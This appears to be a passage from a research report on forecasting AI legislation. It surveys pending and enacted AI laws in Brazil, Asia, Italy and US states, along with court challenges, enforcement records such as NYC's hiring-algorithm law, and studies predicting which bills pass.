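The first delay was only clerical, with the Senate taking more than three months to forward the text (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). The special committee then planned to finish its work in December 2025 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). It held the hearings more or less on time, according to the research group Data Privacy Brasil (2025), but did not then reach a decision. An official timetable is an inside view, so it is as suspect as the textbook team's two-year guess.

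Motta said he postponed the vote because the Chamber was still working on its text and first needed an understanding with the Senate, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. His caution makes sense because any change by the Chamber sends the bill back to the Senate. A second bill, from the executive, proposes a national system for governing AI, and Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) expected deputies to consider the two together. In an opinion article, the same newspaper argued that the main bill could produce the opposite of the legal certainty its supporters promised.

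Brazil's congressional term ends on 31 January 2027. The Chamber's rules shelve many unfinished bills at the end of a term but exempt those that came from the Senate, so this bill is at less risk than most. The new Chamber would have to set up another special committee, which would probably delay the bill further. Deputies also have other AI bills to consider. In June 2026 a committee approved one on consumers' rights, with duties on transparency, human review and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

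Each of Brazil's two chambers approved its own general AI bill without accepting the other's. The Chamber of Deputies approved an earlier and lighter bill, PL 21/2020, in 2021. The Senate never passed it as it stood and instead considered it together with Bill 2338 and several others, as the agenda in the Senado Federal's *Resultado da 23ª Reunião da CTIA, em 28 de novembro de 2024* (2024) shows. A vote in one chamber is much weaker evidence that a bill will become law in Brazil than in a US state, where a company-facing AI bill that has passed one chamber has about an even chance of becoming law.

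Companies in Brazil still face binding AI rules while Congress delays its AI bill. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports that the country's electoral court has set strict requirements, effective immediately, for the 2026 campaign.

### Passed: South Korea, Japan, Italy and Vietnam

The four countries' laws have similar titles but very different effects on companies that develop AI.

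| Law | Passed | In force | New duties on private developers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | December 2024 | January 2026 | Yes | Fines up to 30 million won, on hold for at least a year |
| Japan, AI promotion act | May 2025 | Fully from September 2025 | Only a general duty to cooperate | None |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 | Few beyond EU rules | Prison for harmful deepfakes, and copyright penalties |
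| Vietnam, Law on AI | December 2025 | March 2026 | Yes | Left largely to other laws and government decrees |

South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closest to a frontier safety law. If a system is trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets further criteria, its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI or high-impact AI, which includes systems used in health care and lending. Providers of high-impact systems must manage risks and keep a person in charge of those systems. Large foreign companies need a representative in South Korea.

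The maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won (about $20,000), roughly a fiftieth of the maximum for a first violation in California or Illinois. A company that neglects its safety duties can generally be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. The science ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the earliest could come in January 2027.

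Whether the law already counts as enforceable depends on how a forecaster interprets that promise. The duties are in force and the ministry has the legal power to enforce them, so the law meets the formal definition, but a company that broke the rules in 2026 had little reason to expect a fine. A forecasting question that requires "fines available and not suspended" would resolve differently from one that requires only "duties in force".

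Japan's AI promotion act is law, but it is not an enforceable mandate. The cabinet submitted it in February 2025, and the Diet passed it within three months. According to Stanford HAI, the act sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to write a national AI plan. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, and officials can investigate harmful uses and offer guidance, but the act contains no penalty for refusing.

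Supporters of Japan's approach argue that companies usually follow official guidance and that a light law avoids driving AI investment elsewhere. Guidance may well influence companies that value good relations with Japanese ministries, but it gives the government much less influence over a foreign developer that decides the guidance is too costly to follow.

The Italian government's AI bill took about 17 months to go from cabinet approval to its final vote in September 2025. The law sets a prison sentence of one to five years for causing harm by spreading deepfakes. It also requires lawyers and other professionals to tell their clients, and employers to tell their workers, when they use AI. But it expressly adds no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the EU AI Act. The main exception is its copyright provisions, which penalise the unlawful extraction of text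 and data from protected works, including by AI.

Italy has enforceable AI rules, but most of them bind people who use AI. Frontier developers' safety duties in Italy come from EU law and would apply even if the Italian parliament had rejected the country's AI bill.

Vietnam's Law on AI sorts systems by risk and sets the strictest requirements for the riskiest. Providers of high-risk systems must check that the systems comply before release and manage their risks afterwards. The law took effect less than three months after the National Assembly passed it, but its requirements apply to new systems first. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health care, education and finance.

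A parliamentary vote is a weaker test of a bill in Vietnam's one-party system than in South Korea or Italy. The leadership settles most disagreements before a bill reaches the assembly, which rarely rejects one. It is harder to predict whether the government will submit a bill, what the bill will contain and how officials will apply it.

Two of the four laws impose new duties on developers and penalties for breaching them, and both were still being phased in at the end of 2026. The four laws and the failed bills in Canada and Britain are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the share that passed is not a usable base rate.

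### On a legislative plan: China

China has discussed a general AI law for years without passing one. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its annual legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

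The announcement makes a law more likely but sets no date for one. A place on a legislative plan is closer to a British minister's promise than to a bill before Parliament, and items can be dropped, as happened in the 2025 plan. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, rarely votes down a bill that the leadership supports, so a forecaster should focus, as in Vietnam, on when the government will submit a draft.

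Anyone looking only for a single AI law would also miss most of the rules that already bind companies in China. Regulators have issued measures on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI under existing statutes. In March 2025 they finalised mandatory labels for AI-generated content, as Stanford HAI notes, and in October 2025 the legislature added a provision on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It was still unclear in early December 2026 whether China would pass a comprehensive AI statute.

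### What international counts can show

The most widely available international count of AI laws comes from Stanford HAI, which uses data from Digital Policy Alert, a group that tracks technology policy. The count covers laws that G20 countries passed between 2016 and 2025.

| Country | AI-related laws, 2016–25 |
|---|---|
| United States (federal) | 25 |
| South Korea | 17 |
| France, Japan | 10 each |
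| Italy | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 6 |
| Germany, Russia | 5 each |
| Brazil | 3 |
| Australia | 2 |
| Argentina, Canada, China, India | 1 each |

These figures show that legislative activity has grown and that a few countries account for much of it. The G20 countries had no AI laws on record in 2016 and passed 11 in 2025 alone. But the dataset, like Stanford HAI's state figures, leaves out failed and pending bills, so it can't show what share of bills pass.

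Combining one source's count of laws with another source's count of bills does not give a reliable passage rate. Dividing the 25 US laws by PolicyCast's 558 federal AI bills would give 4.5 percent, while PolicyCast's own count of laws gives 2.5 percent.

The count also gives every law the same weight, as Stanford HAI warns. Japan's act, which has no penalties, counts as much as South Korea's, which has fines. China's total is one, but this reveals little because regulators make most of the rules there. Germany and Italy have different totals, although the same EU rules bind frontier developers in both. Stanford HAI changed its method for this edition, so comparing the totals with those in its 2025 report could create a false trend.

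Even a complete list of bills would not be enough to calculate how often AI bills become law, because the rate depends on how merged bills are counted. In South Korea, legislators introduced 19 AI bills, which a National Assembly committee merged into one. The Assembly passed the committee's bill and recorded the originals as discarded because the new text had absorbed them. The success rate is 5 percent if every bill number is counted separately (1 of 20), but 100 percent if each original counts as a success because part of it became law.

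A forecaster would probably have wanted to know whether the Assembly would pass a general AI law before its term ended, which neither rate measures. Answering that means treating each term as one trial. Legislators in the previous Assembly had also merged several AI bills, and a subcommittee approved the result in February 2023, but it expired with the term in May 2024. The next Assembly passed its version seven months later. That is one success in two terms, too few to estimate a rate.

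## From signature to enforcement: delay, repeal, court challenges and inactive enforcers

Of 16 major state AI laws signed in 2024 and 2025 that put duties on companies, ten took effect unchanged and on their original date. Legislators delayed or cut back three, courts struck down two, and a lawsuit held up the remaining one for four months. Public penalties are much rarer than laws in force. The best-studied case, New York City's law on hiring algorithms, suggests that regulators find few violations partly because they do little to look for them.

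### What happened to 16 laws

Nobody seems to publish a survival rate for signed AI laws, so the list below is hand-picked. It includes broad or widely discussed laws and leaves out narrow ones, such as Oregon's rule on nursing titles.

| Law | Signed | First date | Current date | Changes and lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah SB 149, telling people they are dealing with AI | March 2024 | 1 May 2024 | Same | Narrowed in 2025 |
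| Colorado SB 24-205, high-risk AI | May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | Replacement due 1 January 2027 | Delayed, then replaced; xAI sued |
| Illinois HB 3773, AI in employment | August 2024 | 1 January 2026 | Same | None known |
| California AB 2839, election deepfakes | September 2024 | On signing | None | Struck down |
| California AB 2655, election deepfakes on platforms | September 2024 | 1 January 2025 | None | Struck down |
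| California SB 942, marking AI-generated content | September 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Delayed in 2025, with new duties added |
| California SB 1120, health insurers | September 2024 | 1 January 2025 | Same | None known |
| California AB 2013, training data summaries | September 2024 | 1 January 2026 | Same | xAI sued, but the law stayed in force |
| Utah HB 452, mental health chatbots | March 2025 | 7 May 2025 | Same | None known |
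| New York, AI companions | May 2025 | 5 November 2025 | Same | None known |
| New York, algorithmic price disclosure | May 2025 | 8 July 2025 | 10 November 2025 | Retailers sued and lost |
| Texas HB 149 (TRAIGA) | June 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Same | None known |
| Illinois HB 1806, AI therapy | August 2025 | On signing | Same | None known |
| California SB 53, frontier models | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Same | None known |
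| California SB 243, companion chatbots | October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Same | None known |
| New York RAISE Act, frontier models | December 2025 | March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Cut back in March 2026 |

Ten of 16 is 63 percent, with a Wilson interval of 39 to 82 percent. The two Californian election laws count as failures from the start because the courts found that a higher law barred them. By early December 2026, 12 of the 16 were in force, because California's rule on marking AI-generated content and New York's rule on prices had taken effect. The assumed probabilities for the hypothetical frontier bill's last two steps, 0.80 and 0.75, multiply to 0.60, so they were about right for a well-known state law.

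The share would be higher for ordinary mandates, since few companies would sue over a rule about a nursing title, and for laws that take effect quickly. Legislators postponed two of the four laws that gave companies more than a year to prepare, but only one of the other 12. A long lead time gives opponents at least one more legislative session to ask for changes. Four laws are too few to measure this effect, but Colorado's history shows how it can work.

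### Colorado SB 24-205

Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 in May 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. From 1 February 2026, developers of these systems would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to Plural Policy's *SB 24-205* (2024). Deployers would have had a similar duty. Forman, Glasser and Shah report in *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* that Polis signed with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect.

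Colorado legislators had 20 months to revise the state's AI law but could not agree on changes. The 2025 regular session and a special session that August both ended without any substantive change, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*. Legislators instead moved the law's effective date to 30 June 2026. The bill that did this, SB 25B-004, is still titled "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems". CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a law that requires disclosures and impact assessments, but the official summary reproduced in Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025) shows that the enacted text only delayed the effective date.

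In October 2025 Polis set up a working group that included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, technology companies and investors. On 17 March 2026 the group unanimously backed a draft to replace the law. xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement to pause enforcement.

After two years of disagreement, Colorado replaced SB 24-205 in less than two weeks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May and passed it 34 to 1 on 7 May. The House passed an amended version 57 to 6 on 9 May, the Senate accepted the changes on 12 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. SB 24-205 therefore never took effect, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) confirms.

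The table compares the two laws, using the same marks as for the frontier bills. Its entries for the new law come mainly from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| Item | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Technology that "materially influences" one | Narrowed |
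| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | No rule | Removed |
| Risk-management programme | Required of deployers | No rule | Removed |
| Impact assessments | Required of deployers | No rule | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required | No rule | Removed |
| Technical documents for deployers | Required | Required | Kept |
| Notice to people that the system is in use | Required | Required | Kept |
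| Explanation after an adverse decision | Required | Required within 30 days | Kept |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Required | Kept |
| Human review of an adverse decision | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable | Narrowed |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem | Narrowed |

The weakening score is 0.5. As in California and New York, the disclosure duties mostly survived, but the rules on conduct did not. CFO Dive notes that the new law drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination. In Colorado, though, legislators made the cuts two years after the governor had signed the stricter text.

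Supporters of the new law can say that it gives people rights they can use. Someone an employer rejects with the help of an algorithm can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the system. Existing law still prohibits discrimination, and the act divides fault between developer and deployer when someone sues under it, as Vivek (2026) explains in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the legislature's staff.

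In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC objects that the act exempts many of the industries most likely to use these systems and doesn't let people sue companies for violating it. Hospitals and other businesses covered by federal health privacy law, for example, are exempt from most of the act's duties. Relying on individual rights to detect discrimination is a deeper problem, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and bias usually shows up only across hundreds. SB 24-205 would have required companies to look for such patterns in impact assessments.

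### Whether Colorado can enforce the replacement in January

The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, but Colorado's attorney general first has to write rules on what companies must disclose after an adverse decision. His office filed a draft on 11 August and took comments until 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Businesses asked for more time, but the office kept the January date and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

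Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement doesn't bind the office later and doesn't define the violations it refers to. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. His criticism of the statement is fair, but it also means that a company can't safely ignore the law in 2027.

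The April court order is a bigger obstacle because the pause also covers any replacement passed in the same session (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). The pause depends on a ruling on an injunction request that xAI had not yet filed. The company must file it within 28 days of "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" that replaces it.

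Lawyers can read that deadline in two ways. Davis Wright Tremaine counted 28 days from the signing of the new law, which gives 11 June. If the count starts only when the attorney general adopts final rules, which were still in draft in late October, the deadline could fall as late as January 2027. On that reading, the duties could begin on time while the state still could not punish violations, so the law would be in force but not yet enforceable by the definition used here.

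This history also makes it hard to resolve forecasts about Colorado from a tracker. In July 2026 AI Law Tracker, a commercial compliance site, listed SB 24-205 as enacted with a date of 1 January 2027. Legislators had replaced most of the law's content, but a reader of that entry would conclude that they had only delayed it again.

### Free speech, preemption and interstate commerce

The First Amendment has been the most successful ground for challenging state AI laws so far. California's AB 2839 restricted the distribution of deceptive AI-generated or altered election content in the months around a vote. It took effect when Governor Newsom signed it on 17 September 2024. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued at once. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law on 2 October and struck it down in August 2025. The law regulated speech based on its content, which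 a state may do only if nothing less restrictive would work, and Mendez thought that candidates and others could answer false videos with their own speech.

Laws that make companies disclose facts have a better chance of surviving in court. In October 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the National Retail Federation's challenge to New York's rule on disclosing algorithmic prices. But in September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of California's AB 587, which made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The judges thought this forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

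Frontier laws fall between these two. A report that an incident occurred states a fact. A developer could argue that its account of how it judges catastrophic risk is an opinion, although the state would reply that it is asking about the company's own safety procedures. No ruling on SB 53 has yet settled the question.

**Preemption.** AB 2655, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 2839, required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Judge Mendez struck it down in August 2025 without ruling on the free speech claim. He relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A preemption challenge like this one requires an existing federal statute that conflicts with the state law. Section 230 is of little use against a law on how a developer tests its own models, and Congress has not passed any of the broader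 preemption bills before it.

**Interstate commerce.** The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against or excessively burden that trade. Critics of state AI laws say that a company selling a model nationally must in practice follow the strictest state's rules. The main obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs born to tightly confined sows. Farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs, but the Supreme Court upheld dismissal of the industry's challenge and rejected the idea that a law is invalid merely because it has large effects in other states.

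No court seems to have struck down a state AI law on this ground. A challenge could still succeed against a law that favoured local companies or imposed heavy costs for little benefit. SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law don't favour local companies, because they apply the same thresholds to developers wherever they are based.

xAI's suit against Colorado used several arguments at once. Its complaint made six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It also called the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague. The replacement law removed that term and the duty of care attached to it, so xAI will have to build much of its case again.

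### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. In it he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes. The attorney general had to create a task force to challenge laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department had to list problematic ones. Trump also threatened states with the loss of broadband money and other grants. The order could not cancel any state law, because an executive order is not a federal statute.

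Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on time, on 9 January 2026, through the Justice Department memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March, but Jenner & Block noted that it still had not appeared after the Justice Department joined the Colorado case in late April.

| Case | What the Justice Department did | What the court did |
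|---|---|---|
| xAI against Colorado, SB 24-205 | Joined the case in April 2026 with its own complaint | Approved an agreed pause in enforcement |
| xAI against Minnesota, HF 1606 | Filed a statement supporting xAI in August 2026 | Refused to block the law |

Colorado's was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the law violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. In *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, Proskauer said it believed the intervention was the first federal attempt to void a state AI law since the order.

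It is less clear that the task force was behind it. Jenner & Block noted that the department's press release did not mention the task force and its complaint did not mention effects on other states. The order had specifically called for challenges based on interstate commerce, so the omission may mean that the government's lawyers had more confidence in other arguments. The Associated Press reported in June, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had shown no sign of going to court against a state, which is right only if joining a company's lawsuit doesn't count.

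The department's second target, Minnesota's HF 1606, was an odd choice because the White House had said it would not go after state laws protecting consumers and children. The law bans "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to pictures of people, and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the department backed xAI with a statement of interest, a filing that gives the government's view without making it a party to the case.

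xAI lost the first round in Minnesota mostly because it was slow. The timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that the company sued on 27 July, almost three months after the governor had signed the law and five days before it took effect. The judge refused an emergency order on 31 July because the delay suggested that the harm wasn't urgent. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, finding no irreparable harm. He wrote that he had concluded "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He did not consider whether the law violates free speech, and xAI appealed the same day.

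Neither case has tested the administration's legal theory. Colorado's attorney general agreed to a pause while legislators rewrote a law that the governor disliked. Minnesota's attorney general contested every step and kept the state's law in force. It therefore makes sense for a forecaster to ask whether a state will defend its law before asking whether the law is constitutional. California will almost certainly defend SB 53, since Newsom presents it as a model for other states.

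The order's larger effect may have been political. Brennen suggested that federal pressure may help explain why fewer states passed AI laws in early 2026. But Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. The threat may have discouraged final votes more than proposals. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, two months after its repeal.

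### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest enforcement record of any US law written specifically for AI. The City Council passed it in 2021. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city postponed enforcement twice while it wrote rules, first from January to April 2023 and then to July. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

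In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job seeker would.

| What the students looked for | Employers that had posted it | Share of 391 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | 18 | 4.6% |
| Notice to candidates | 13 | 3.3% |

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may have concluded that a recruiter's involvement takes its tool outside the law, or may be ignoring its duties. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart, so these numbers don't show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. Nearly all the published audits reported results better than the usual warning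 level for discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools, partly because complaining was difficult. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

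The auditors did not prove those violations, and some companies may have had good explanations, but the gap between one and 17 is evidence that a lack of cases is an unreliable sign of compliance. Complaints are a poor way to enforce such a law because few candidates ever learn that an algorithm rejected them. The problem is worse for frontier safety, where the company holds the relevant evidence. This is the main practical argument for whistleblower protection, incident reports and the audits that Illinois has added.

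### Enforcement of the newer laws

California has been able to enforce SB 53 since January 2026. The attorney general's November suit against OpenAI is the closest to a first enforcement case, but SB 53 may not cover the incident behind it. New York cannot yet enforce RAISE, because the law's main duties begin in January 2027. Utah, New York and California have had chatbot laws in force for 11 to 19 months, but none of the three states seems to have announced a penalty under them.

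Some enforcement may never become public, because a regulator may not file a case if a company complies after a warning letter. Texas gives a company 60 days to fix a violation of TRAIGA before the attorney general can sue, and Colorado's new law contains a similar period until 2030, with exceptions for knowing or repeated violations. California's SB 243 also lets injured users sue, so the first case under it could be a private lawsuit.

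Companies often obey laws without being penalised, so weak enforcement does not necessarily mean weak compliance. Large companies employ lawyers to keep them out of court, and their customers and insurers may ask for proof of compliance. In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework describing how it would comply. Employers also took Colorado's first law seriously while its future was in doubt. In April 2026, Proskauer told them to prepare as though it would take effect that June, even though xAI had already sued. The Chamber of Commerce's request for another twelve months suggests that companies planned to comply with the new law, since those that expected to ignore it would have little reason to ask for more time.

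This evidence shows that companies prepare for the laws, but it is weaker evidence that the laws change what companies do. Anthropic had already published safety policies voluntarily for years, and legal advice shows what lawyers recommend, not what their clients did. Good evidence would compare the same companies before and after a duty began, or companies just above and below a revenue threshold. Local Law 144 suggests the effect may be limited. At least 18 employers published audits although they faced little risk of a fine, but the law's vague scope gave the others an easy reason not to.

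Whether companies comply early also depends on whether they believe the deadline will hold. After the delays in Colorado and the EU, their lawyers have reason to suggest waiting the next time a state sets a distant deadline.

A forecast needs separate probabilities for whether a law will be in force, enforceable and enforced. A well-known state law that imposes duties on companies has had roughly a 60 percent chance of taking effect on time and as signed. The chance of a public penalty within the first year is much lower. If none of the ten laws that took effect on time has yet led to a penalty, the upper limit by the 3/n rule is about 30 percent, and the true chance is probably well below that.

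## Adjusting the rate for a particular bill and a particular year

The stage a bill has reached is the best guide to whether it will become law. A state AI bill that would put duties on companies has about an 11 percent chance of becoming law when a legislator files it, and about a 50 percent chance once one chamber has passed it. The sponsor's party also matters. In the US House, bills from the majority party have left committee about three times as often as bills from the minority. A surge of public concern is harder to adjust for, because it usually brings more bills but only sometimes more laws.

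### The sponsor and the committee

Committees stop most bills in Congress. In *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012) studied 51,762 bills introduced in the US House between 1993 and 2011. Committees sent 13.2 percent of them to the full chamber. Over the nine Congresses, the rate averaged 18 percent for majority-party sponsors and 6 percent for minority-party sponsors. The advantage went to whichever party controlled the House. Republicans got 3.4 percent of their bills out of committee in 1993–94, under a Democratic majority, and 19.7 percent in the next Congress, after they had won the House.

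Most majority-party bills still die, so knowing the sponsor's party improves an estimate of a bill's chances more than it improves a yes-or-no prediction. Predicting that every bill of 2009–10 would die in committee would have been wrong for 12.6 percent of them. A model trained on earlier Congresses, using facts about sponsors and committees, was wrong for 11.8 percent. Adding the words of the bills cut the error to 9.6 percent. This fuller model predicted that 434 bills would survive, and 314 of them did, but it missed another 514 that survived. Many of the words it associated with survival came from minor legislation, such as local land transfers and the naming of federal buildings, so they are little help in predicting the fate of a bill that regulates an industry.

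*Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2018) measures the sponsor's influence differently, by scoring each member of Congress from 1973 to 2015 on how many bills the member introduced and how far each one went, giving more weight to later stages and more important bills. The average score is 1.0. With other traits held constant, belonging to the majority party added 0.47 in the House and 0.41 in the Senate. Chairing a committee added 3.12 in the House but only 1.09 in the Senate, where individual members have more power to advance their own bills.

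Chairs have since lost some of this advantage. Volden and Wiseman's *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* covers 2023 and 2024 and uses a slightly revised scoring method.

| Average score, 2023–24 | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Minority-party members | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Majority-party members | 1.44 | 1.11 |
| Committee chairs | 2.47 | 1.51 |

These scores measure a legislator's total output, so they don't convert directly into the chance that one bill passes, but the law counts allow a rough estimate for the House. Members averaged nearly 23 bills and fewer than 0.5 laws each, so about 2 percent of their bills became law. Chairs averaged 1.05 laws. If they introduced about as many bills as other members, between 4 and 5 percent of their bills became law.

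The number of laws a member has sponsored can also be a poor measure of success, because text often passes inside other bills. Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced 59 bills in 2023–24. None became law on its own, but large parts of 11 became law inside other measures. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat in the minority, did the same with ten of his 30. For an AI provision that could go into the annual defense authorization, a sponsor's record of getting text into other bills is more informative than the number of laws in the sponsor's name.

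Bills with support from the other party are also more likely to become law. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan sponsored 15 bills that became law in 2023–24, and apart from the ones naming post offices, each had at least one Republican cosponsor. A study in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series* found the same association between bipartisanship and success in 401,720 bills from 43 state legislatures. This is probably partly because uncontroversial bills attract cosponsors from both parties and would have passed anyway.

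### How much the stage adds

*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) tested how well a model could predict which bills in Congress would become law. For each Congress from 2001 to 2015, Nay trained the model on earlier Congresses and had it forecast the outcome of each bill. The test covered 68,863 bills, of which about 4 percent became law. Nay scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

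| Information used | Brier score at introduction | Brier score with the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Past enactment rate in the same chamber | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Text of the bill | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Sponsor, committee, date and similar facts | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text and facts together | 0.029 | 0.021 |

For newly introduced bills, predictions from the text alone did no better on this measure than the past rate. Predictions from facts such as the sponsor's party did somewhat better. With the latest version of each bill, the combined model's improvement over the past rate rose from 17 to 40 percent. Much of this gain probably comes from the stage the bill had reached. In 87 percent of cases the latest text was still the original because the bill had gone no further, so a revised text is a sign of progress.

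The Affordable Care Act of 2010 is an extreme example. It began as a short bill on housing taxes for members of the armed services, and Nay's model gave that version a 23 percent chance of becoming law. After legislators replaced the text, the model gave the final version a 60 percent chance. A forecaster who read only the introduced bill would have been assessing a different proposal, as with the Illinois frontier law, which began as a change to a lending statute.

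The best evidence on the states comes from *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018). The three researchers worked at FiscalNote, a company that sells legislative data, and used about a million bills to build models for every state and Washington, DC. The models predicted whether a bill would pass its first chamber or at least get a recorded floor vote there. On average, 41 percent of a state's bills met that standard.

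| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The more common outcome in that state | 68% |
| Title and short description | 73% |
| Sponsors | 76% |
| Committee and basic facts about the bill | 81% |
| Sponsors, committee and basic facts | 85% |
| All of the above | 86% |
| All of the above, plus later events | 94% |

The 94 percent is less impressive than it looks because the later events include committee votes and recommendations, which often come just before the floor vote the model has to predict. The 86 percent may also be somewhat high for real forecasting. The researchers tested each model on a tenth of the bills at a time rather than on a later session, so it could learn from other bills of the same year.

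Their results suggest that one national adjustment would not suit every state. Fewer than 15 percent of bills reached the floor in New Jersey and Massachusetts, compared with about 75 percent in Colorado and Arkansas. Having a majority-party sponsor was among the strongest predictors in Wisconsin and Kentucky but among the weakest in Texas, where parties have less control over the legislature. Howard and Provins (2026) argue in *When Process Becomes Power* that chamber rules help determine how much each party can achieve. Basing the size of an adjustment on the state's own recent sessions is therefore safer.

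### What PolicyCast adds for AI bills

Le and colleagues used their PolicyCast dataset to test whether language models could predict the outcomes of 99 AI bills, of which 38 passed and 61 failed. The models received a summary of each bill and its provisions, without phrases such as "signed into law" that would reveal the result. They also received the 2.5 percent historical rate for federal AI bills.

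| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the bill was US federal, and nothing else | 0.86 |
| Text of the bill | 0.80 |
| Text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Eight simulated participants, then a combined forecast | 0.96 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of adopted bills that a method predicts correctly with the share of failed bills it predicts correctly. Predicting failure every time would be correct for 61 of the 99 bills (62 percent), but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 because it would get all of the failed bills right and none of the adopted ones. A method that correctly predicted 35 of the 38 adopted bills (92 percent) and 49 of the 61 failed ones (80 percent) would score 0.86.

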